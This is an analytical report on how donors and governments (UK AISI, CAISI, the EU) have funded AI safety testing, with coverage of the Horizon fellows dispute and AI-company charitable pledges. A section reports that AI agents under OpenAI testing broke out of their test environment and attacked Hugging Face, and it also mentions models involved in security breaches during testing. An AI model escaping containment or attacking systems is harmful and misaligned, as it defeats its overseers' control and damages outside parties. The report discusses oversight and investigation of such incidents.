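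METR joined the institute's consortium, a forum for companies, universities and nonprofits. Membership is not a contract and does not show that the government paid METR. The transfer of test methods is also an inference. Christiano knew ARC Evals' approach well, and the US and UK governments had agreed to make their institutes' work compatible, so the methods could have reached the US institute directly or through the UK one.

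RAND offers some evidence on whether philanthropy-funded policy ideas reached government. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, claimed that its analyses had informed a key executive action, though he had reason to overstate its influence. He probably meant the October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

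In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, who was part of the same circle, circulated a plan to make companies obtain a licence before developing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Two senators later proposed their own licensing scheme, but Congress did not pass one.

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022 and had given nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. A 1970 American law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

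The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes Horizon fellowships as placements of one or two years, meant to give policymakers technical help they lacked. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fellow in another senator's office had come directly from OpenAI.

Critics made three separate complaints:

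- The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that a focus on human extinction would distract legislators from present harms, such as bias and misinformation.
- Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had a policy interest.
- David Skaggs, who used to chair the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

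Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

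Politico found an August 2022 document that weakens part of this reply. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview, so the document is evidence that it preferred candidates with this interest, not that it tested their beliefs.

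Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in writing that the network was "covertly wielding influence". Skaggs's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a senator who knew that Horizon paid a fellow might not know who funded Horizon.

Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic, and one of the organisation's programme officers sat on the company's board. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the investment to charity, and Open Philanthropy said that the programme officer had no financial stake in Anthropic.

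Open Philanthropy also argued that rules on the most powerful models would burden large companies and spare smaller ones. Raji thought licensing would protect the leaders from competition. Both effects are possible, because a small company would avoid the burden while its models were weak but would need a licence once it tried to catch up.

None of this shows how much difference the fellows made. One senator's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and another said its fellow always worked under senior staff. The fellows in Congress are also a poor explanation for the American institute, because the executive branch created it without a new law. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, so taxpayers took over a salary that a donor had paid. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would eventually employ enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

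### ChatGPT, the companies and the ministers

Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for seven years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No government opened a testing institute in those years, but Britain announced its Taskforce five months after the release. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, and the rapid progress that followed, did much more than the grants to persuade governments to act. Canada and several other countries also announced institutes, although they may have been copying Britain.

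AI companies also influenced the Taskforce. In July 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity, proposed that it concentrate on evaluating the most advanced models, looking for unknown and dangerous abilities, and improving the science of measurement (Clark 2023, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*). By September the Taskforce had a similar focus. The institute also could not have tested models before release unless companies gave it access.

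This influence is hard to separate from philanthropy's. ARC Evals had tested Anthropic's models before Clark wrote his essay, so he may have been passing on an idea that donors had paid to develop. Anthropic could equally have reached the idea through its own research.

British ministers took some of the initiative themselves. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, recruited her department's first specialist, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who interrupted his doctorate to join in April 2023. Hogarth reported to both Donelan and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and credits them with deciding to make the Taskforce a longer-term institute. Researchers supported by donors might still have influenced the ministers, but the public documents do not show it.

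Philanthropy probably mattered more for how quickly the British team could start. Hogarth assembled a research group and a set of partners within 11 weeks. ARC Evals already had tests and had worked with two of the main companies, so the government did not have to start from nothing. Ashton Carter's research group gave senators a similar head start in 1991.

### How strong the seedbed claim is in each country

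Both governments built their own version of work that donors had funded. The positions at the end of 2024 were these:

| Question | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays now? | The government for its institute; mostly donors for METR and Redwood | The government for its institute; mostly donors for METR and Redwood |
| Who does the work? | Government researchers, with outside partners | Government staff, with a consortium of outside members |
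| Whose design is in use? | The institute's own software, with some test areas shared with ARC Evals and Apollo | Unclear, though ARC's founder led the work on safety |
| Is there a legal duty to continue? | No; ministers created the institute | No; the executive branch created the institute |

In Britain, there is a reasonably strong case that philanthropy helped supply the AI institute's early staff and methods. The government named three donor-funded groups as sources of recruits and said it would work closely with ARC Evals. Without philanthropy, the institute would probably have started more slowly and relied more on people and tests from the companies it was supposed to check. The government would probably still have created it, because ministers had a reason to act and money to spend.

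The claim is weaker for the United States. Christiano's appointment makes it likely that donor-funded testing had some influence on the institute's tests, but there is little public evidence about the rest of its staff or any contracts with donor-funded evaluators. The case for influence on policy relies heavily on RAND's account of its own importance.

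## How far governments have taken over AI safety work, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, Britain was paying for a well-staffed institute that tests AI models. The American equivalent had little money, no permanent director and no recent published results. Private donors were spending several times as much as the two institutes combined, and the gap was widening.

### Private and public money compared

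Coefficient Giving granted about 400 million dollars for AI safety and related risks in 2025, according to its public grant lists, and could give 1 billion in this field in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, the donor adviser that had planned to replace part of MacArthur's nuclear funding, directed more than 60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 amount.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion (expected) |
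| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million (expected) |
| Other private funders | About $95 million | About $430 million (expected), over half from the OpenAI Foundation |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| CAISI | $10 million | About $15 million, including part of a loan |

The rows for the two institutes use each government's financial year. On these figures, private funders gave more than five times what the two institutes received in 2025, and would give nearly 19 times as much in 2026.

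The private figures are rough estimates. The estimate for 2026 doubles the 177 million dollar rise in Longview's published running total during the first half of the year, so one unusually large gift could distort it. Some money is also counted twice, as in the totals for earlier years. Private donors fund training, policy work and many kinds of research, while the institutes concentrate on testing, so the ratio does not show who does more testing.

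Even if these estimates contain large errors, the trend in AI safety funding differs from the older cases. Foundations' share of the money for international crop research fell quickly once governments began contributing. In AI safety, the main private funds gave about 81 million dollars in 2024, roughly what UK AISI now gets in a year, and private giving has since grown much faster than either institute's budget.

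Britain's Alignment Project pools public and private money. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the AI companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

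A government created the Alignment Project and then invited donors to join, reversing the usual order in which philanthropy comes first. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round, so at most about one in 13 succeeded. The institute planned to take new applications that summer. It later wrote on the project's page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

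### Britain's extra 120 million pounds

UK AISI had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of the science department that runs it (DSIT, 2026).

The department had not planned for further growth. DSIT (2025) set out £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030 to "maintain current operations", and described its figures as a guide. Inflation would have reduced the real value of that budget every year.

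The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period. If the government spreads it over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than before.

Security incidents are the most likely reason for the increase. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the plan with a year in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security breaches during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The trade association techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its budget submission, according to its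 *Budget Bytes* (2026). Nothing suggests that donors brought about this decision, though they may have helped make the institute good enough to be worth expanding.

The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies set the prices of those models, so providing the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. The lab will depend on the two companies for some of its main tools.

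### How the American centre lost its director and stopped publishing

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told the centre to oppose what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

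The centre continued to test models and published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported establishing the centre in law but wanted it to focus on standards.

Its position then weakened over several months:

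- In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.
- In May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website.
- In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.
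- Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the standards agency NIST, the centre's parent body, became acting director.
- In October officials were planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

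The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two anonymous former officials who say that the centre's officials informally report to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

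The second view has some merit, because the centre had little influence where it was. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then reopened access to them. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but that the decision came from a struggle among the president's advisers. The companies' safety documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest private donor in this field, but the Associated Press confirms much of Transformer's account of the centre's troubles.

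Estimates of the funding gap between the American and British centres vary with which money is included. Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, which is consistent with 10 million dollars against £60 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as the American centre, which it credits with about 15 million dollars this year. That figure includes half of a 10 million dollar loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects.

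The American centre received 10 million dollars in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, so Congress had settled on that amount before private giving rose sharply. This makes free-riding on private donors a poor explanation for the small budget.

### Two House bills, for 100 million and 20 million dollars a year

Reports that a House bill would give the centre 100 million dollars a year combine two different texts. Both are authorisation texts, so neither would provide money without a separate appropriation.

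The larger figure is the 100 million dollars a year that the Great American AI Act would authorise for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the nearly 270-page draft to get comments and had not formally introduced it. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models, which cost it support among Democrats.

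Obernolte put the centre into a shorter bill, H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it authorises 20 million dollars a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The total would be 120 million dollars over six years, compared with 300 million over three years in the draft.

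Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. According to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling was another reason. At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the centre needed more money, partly because the experts it wants can earn far more in private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Obernolte's estimate of "closer to $100 million a year".

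For now the centre's funding depends on the unfinished annual spending bills, and a stopgap measure would normally keep it at about 10 million dollars a year. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9363 before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Passing the bill would still help the centre, because Congress would be assigning it duties for the first time and a later president could not abolish it by order. But the White House removed Burns and stopped the reports while the centre had funding from Congress, and a law that set the centre's budget without requiring it to publish would not prevent that from happening again.

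### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions without a person directing each one. Two of the outside groups that examined the incident, METR and Redwood Research, had grown with philanthropic money.

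OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack that month. According to FedScoop, Obernolte said at a House hearing the next day that it showed how urgent the American centre's work was.

Investigating such an attack requires detailed records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result. An agent may book the right flight, for example, after making a huge mistake along the way, and an evaluator will notice the mistake only by examining every step. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the company that ran the agents holds most of the evidence, so outsiders can learn only what it lets them see. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them.

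UK AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to AFP, and Transformer credits it with finding several of the weaknesses listed in the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

The British government could therefore find weaknesses in a model before its release, while charities examined a real incident afterwards. The American centre may have worked on the attack in private, but it was no longer publishing assessments. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had to rely more on OpenAI's own account. This is a clear recent example of donors paying for useful work before a government was ready to do it.

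Britain may now take over some of this work. Its October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will need legal powers or the companies' consent to see detailed records of what the agents did. In the United States, more than two dozen members of the House have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess such incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. This is a much weaker arrangement than a permanent team of investigators.

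### Audits paid for by the companies

Outside checks could also grow with AI companies, rather than donors or taxpayers, paying for most of them. The companies would hire independent auditors, as companies already do for their financial accounts, because a law required it or because they had promised to.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

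Legislators have been working on binding versions. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models, and California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, concerns a system for enrolling auditors with the state. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act takes its provisions from the Great American AI Act and proposes audits and public reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan was rewriting it in November. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The Democrats won both houses in November and will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances there, though Trump could still veto it.

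Company-paid audits make those who create the risk pay for checking it, and their funding does not depend on a foundation's interests or an annual vote. But the auditor needs its clients' approval. If an audit firm has five clients that pay equal fees, a harsh report that drives one away costs it a fifth of its income, while a lenient report costs it nothing unless the danger it missed becomes public, which may take years.

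Financial auditing has the same problem. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 American law made a committee of the board, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also created a regulator, funded by fees on companies, to inspect audit firms. The draft Great American AI Act would copy part of this by having CAISI license and oversee the auditors. It would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor but let them ignore its recommendations.

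Britain wants a market in outside checks too, but techUK points out that the government's plan for one has no dedicated funding.

A move to paid audits could reduce the need for grants to evaluators, though it would not transfer the work to the state. METR could not sell audits to AI companies without giving up its rule against taking their money. Donors might have good reason to keep funding a few groups like METR, since an evaluator with no clients is better placed to say when paid auditors are too lenient.

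### The four questions in late 2026

The European Union, by contrast, began with a law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them. It also lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that break the rules.

| Question | Britain | United States | European Union |
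| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays now? | Government for UK AISI; governments, companies and donors for the Alignment Project | Government for a small centre; mostly donors for METR and Redwood | The EU budget for the AI Office; companies for the tests they must run |
| Who does the work? | More than 100 technical staff at the institute | A much smaller government team, with charities investigating the largest incident | Companies, with the AI Office supervising them |
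| Whose design is in use? | Mostly the institute's own, influenced by donor-funded evaluators | Hard to tell since publication stopped | The EU's own legislation |
| Is there a legal duty to continue? | No | No, unless Congress passes H.R. 9363 or something like it | Yes, under the AI Act |

Britain has gone furthest in taking over work that donors started. A Conservative government created the institute, and a Labour government has kept it and is now increasing its budget. Support from both parties makes the institute more secure than its lack of a statute suggests, although a future government could still close it without legislation. The government has mainly taken over testing, while donors still pay for much of the wider research and for independent evaluators such as METR.

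The American centre has also survived a change of government, but it has lost much of its independence and public role. The handoff from donors to government there has gone backwards since 2024, because outsiders can no longer read the results of the model tests the centre still runs. The EU has the strongest legal duty, but its AI Office is more a new regulator than a successor to donor-funded work.

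## Whether AI fortunes make a state handoff unnecessary

Private donors already spend far more on AI safety than the British and American institutes do, and people at the AI companies have promised much more than they have given. If even a small part of that money went to safety, donors could keep funding the current work for many years, and it would be less obvious why a government would need to take it over.

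### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the Utah news site KSL, the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates that they hold about 1.69 billion shares in total, which makes the pledge worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The individual holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to almost the same number of shares.

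Anthropic repeated the pledge in the prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Sataua, the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. They may use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let the donor recommend grants later. American law sets no deadline for those grants, so a founder could fulfill the entire pledge years before any working charity received the money.

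Anthropic has also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. That is nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, or about $71 billion at the listing price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. It is therefore not a private foundation and is not subject to the rule that foundations pay out about 5 percent a year.

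The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half, but it does not have to. The next threshold is about $124.50 a share, and the price closed at $121.04 on 3 December.

Very little of this fund has a stated purpose. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported in October that the company had not disclosed who would govern the fund, who could apply or when it would pay out. Anthropic also said its safety research has commercial value and will stay within the business, so the fund may go mostly to other causes.

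Employees have gone furthest in giving shares away. About half of them take part in Anthropic's donation-matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August, and handed over about 28 million shares in October. This implies that the employees' own gifts were worth between about $0.7 billion, if all were matched three to one, and $2 billion, if all were matched one to one.

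Much more money may follow. Anthropic has reserved over 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before the end of September. UA.News relays TechCrunch's estimates that those pledges are worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion in October 2025. The Foundation promised that month to spend $25 billion but gave no time frame. In March 2026, it said it would grant $1 billion over the following year.

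A billion dollars is less than 1 percent of the stake. A private foundation with $130 billion invested would generally have to spend about $6.5 billion a year. The billion is still a huge increase for an organisation that granted $7.6 million in 2024 and announced another $40.5 million in December 2025.

The billion also has to cover medical research, jobs and children's mental health. The programme closest to AI safety is "AI resilience", which deals with new problems that more capable AI may cause. On current estimates, the Foundation may give somewhat over $200 million to AI safety in 2026. Its OpenAI shares are harder to sell than Anthropic shares, because OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

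| Source | Value on paper | Promised | Given or granted so far | Set aside for AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's founders | $140 billion | $112 billion, revocable | No published total | No stated amount |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | $200 million for work on AI and jobs | No published total | No stated amount |
| Anthropic's staff, with matching | Depends on the pledges | About $76 billion (estimate) | About $2.7 to $4 billion in shares, in August and October | No stated amount |
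| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion (October 2025) | $25 billion, including $1 billion by early 2027 | $7.6 million in 2024 and $40.5 million in December 2025, then part of the $1 billion | Somewhat over $200 million in 2026 (estimate) |

The valuations for the founders and the fund use the listing price, while TechCrunch's estimate of the staff's gifts uses a slightly higher price. Even the shares that staff have given may still be in donor-advised funds, not yet distributed as grants.

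### Five percent of 37 billion dollars

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted estimate of how much AI fortunes could give to charity each year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes her model, which she published in May 2026. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. A 10 percent annual payout would be $37 billion.

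Her total still looks reasonable. The promised Anthropic shares and the OpenAI stake in the table come to about $389 billion, though that includes the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic had not yet announced in May. The 10 percent payout is much less certain, because it is twice what the law requires of a private foundation and more than ten times the OpenAI Foundation's planned rate.

Most of the $37 billion would go to other causes, such as global health, poverty and animal welfare. If 5 percent went to AI safety, the field would get $1.85 billion a year. That is close to what all the private funders together expected to give it in 2026, so it would roughly double their spending. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and different assumptions change the result a lot:

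| Charitable assets | Paid out each year | Share for AI safety | AI safety money each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $370 billion | 10% | 5% | $1.85 billion |
| $370 billion | 10% | 20% | $7.4 billion |
| $370 billion | 5% | 5% | $925 million |
| $370 billion | 1% | 5% | $185 million |
| $185 billion | 5% | 5% | $463 million |

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. So the share could be well above 5 percent. But even the amount in the fourth row, with a payout close to the OpenAI Foundation's current rate, is about twice the combined budgets of UK AISI and CAISI.

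### The case for leaving the work to donors

If donors can pay for everything, a handoff might only slow the work down. Congress has kept the American centre's funding at $10 million a year while private giving has multiplied. Donors can also match the salaries specialists could earn elsewhere, which governments usually can't do because of civil service pay scales.

Private funders can also act quickly. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research about $36.6 million for work that included AI control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, joined two METR researchers for six days at OpenAI's offices to work out what had happened. A government that began recruiting investigators after the attack would have taken months to do the same.

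More money does not automatically produce more work of this kind. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Funders need people who can judge proposals, and a field with a few hundred experienced researchers cannot spend twice the money in a year without lowering its standards. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who reviewed the Nunn-Lugar grants, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see great danger and great promise in the technology.

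Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, makes a narrower argument in which the state still has a role. He told Smith that working on guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy because government will not move as fast, and "you don't necessarily want" the companies regulating themselves. But once governments are ready to regulate, they could hire the experts whom donors have supported, so on this view the donors' funding achieves its purpose through a handoff to the state.

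Berger also thinks philanthropy is best suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but without a majority of voters or a market behind them. AI safety fitted that description when Open Philanthropy began funding it and people found the subject strange. It fits less well now that legislators hold hearings on rogue agents, so by his test the case for public funding has become stronger.

The move from charity to government is the weak point. Berger says the state institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and richer donors could make this worse. If a nonprofit pays a researcher $300,000 and an agency offers $150,000, the researcher has to give up half their salary to become a regulator. Donors could pay for temporary placements in government, as Horizon does, but those fellowships have already drawn objections about influence.

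### Powers that a donor cannot buy

Greenblatt and the METR researchers saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI gave them access. No grant of any size would have entitled them to see the records if the company had refused.

Governments do not automatically have this power either. UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on the companies' consent much as METR does. Parliament could change this with a statute, which METR's donors could not do. Companies may also admit outsiders for their own reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Thezvi expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company, even if its rivals do not. Anthropic's founders run the company, so they can open it to the evaluators they fund, but they cannot do the same at OpenAI or Google.

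Donors cannot fine companies the way the European Commission can under the AI Act. They can pay researchers to publicise a company's failings, and they can fund lawsuits, which sometimes end in large penalties. But a lawsuit requires the company to have broken a law, and it usually comes after the harm.

Some tests also require classified information. If a model gives a user instructions for part of a nuclear weapon, an evaluator who has never seen a real design may not be able to tell whether the instructions would work. RAND and some other nonprofits partly solve this problem by employing people with security clearances, but the government grants the clearances and decides what each person may see.

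Donors are therefore better suited to funding research, training and the invention of new tests, which don't require compulsion. Forcing an unwilling company to stop, pay or hand over its records still requires a public authority, however much private money is available.

### Donors who profit from the companies under test

An evaluator whose funding depends on Anthropic shares has a reason to avoid findings that would lower the share price. If a donor's charitable fund holds $10 billion of the shares, a report that cuts the price by 5 percent would cost the fund $500 million, almost 14 times Redwood's grant. The evaluator could notice this even if the donor said nothing.

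The opposite bias is possible too. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic, and Redwood's report concerned Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that the investment affected the investigation, but OpenAI's supporters could cite it to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

Coefficient Giving has several ties to Anthropic. According to KSL, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and both sold Anthropic shares in April 2026. Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" and says that Coefficient Giving does not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between the two companies.

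The OpenAI Foundation has a structural conflict of interest. Its board also controls OpenAI's business, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the foundation's resilience programme. He knows the technology far better than most grantmakers, but he would have to decide whether to fund people who might embarrass OpenAI.

Smaller gifts can create a milder dependence. Anthropic is paying for 1,000 fellows to work in nonprofits, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. A charity that relies on a company's free product for its daily work may hesitate to criticise the company.

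Independent boards are one possible remedy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in the company. But the founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and a founder who gives away 98 percent of their stock can still help decide how to vote that share. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

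The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an independent board can lose. Its directors had a formal duty to protect the brand's values, but its owner, Unilever, could still change the business. Unilever fired the brand's chief executive after a dispute over politics and only "informed" the board, according to Fortune (2026). It later spun off its ice cream business.

An independent board would work better at the charity than at the company. A founder could irrevocably give shares to a foundation whose trustees have no connection to AI companies. Those trustees could then fund the company's harshest critics. The founders' current pledges do not require them to give their shares this way.

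Pooled funds offer a similar protection. If ten donors each supply a tenth of a fund and independent experts choose the grants, a donor who wants to punish an evaluator can withdraw at most a tenth of its money. CEPI already gives its investors only a minority of seats on its board, and a government agency runs Britain's Alignment Project. Pooling works less well if most donors own the same shares, because they would all lose money from the same bad news.

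### When AI shares fall

Anthropic's charitable wealth changes by tens of billions of dollars within days. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the giving is "only as big as its share price". The shares reached $115.10 on their first day and closed below the $83 listing price on 24 November. *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* (Hindustan Times) describes this as part of a wider fall in AI stocks. The shares reached their low on 25 November and then recovered (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*).

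| Date in 2026 | Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May, private sale | $58.90 | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| 19 November, listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion | $71 billion |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $100 billion | $63 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $164 billion | $103 billion |

A donor does not need to change the annual budget every time the price moves, but a long fall would force cuts. Such losses have already hit the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which held AOL stock, and the FTX Future Fund's grantees.

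TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when checking them mattered more. Whether it would matter more depends on why the shares fell. If an AI system had caused a disaster, the need for evaluators would rise as their funding dropped, but if the technology had simply stopped improving, the danger might fall along with the funding.

One argument for keeping the shares is that rapid progress in AI would probably raise both the value of AI companies and the risks, so a fund that held AI stock would have the most to spend when the money was most needed. This is a reasonable hedge against fast progress, but it fails if there is a disaster, and it makes the conflict of interest worse.

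Donors can reduce both problems by selling AI shares and buying a broad range of other investments. If a fund sold half its AI stock and put the money into government bonds, a 36 percent fall in the share price, like the one between 19 and 25 November, would reduce the fund's value by about 18 percent. Some selling has begun. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold over $280 million of shares the day after the debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. That was only about 1.4 percent of what each owned, and the article does not indicate that the proceeds were for charity.

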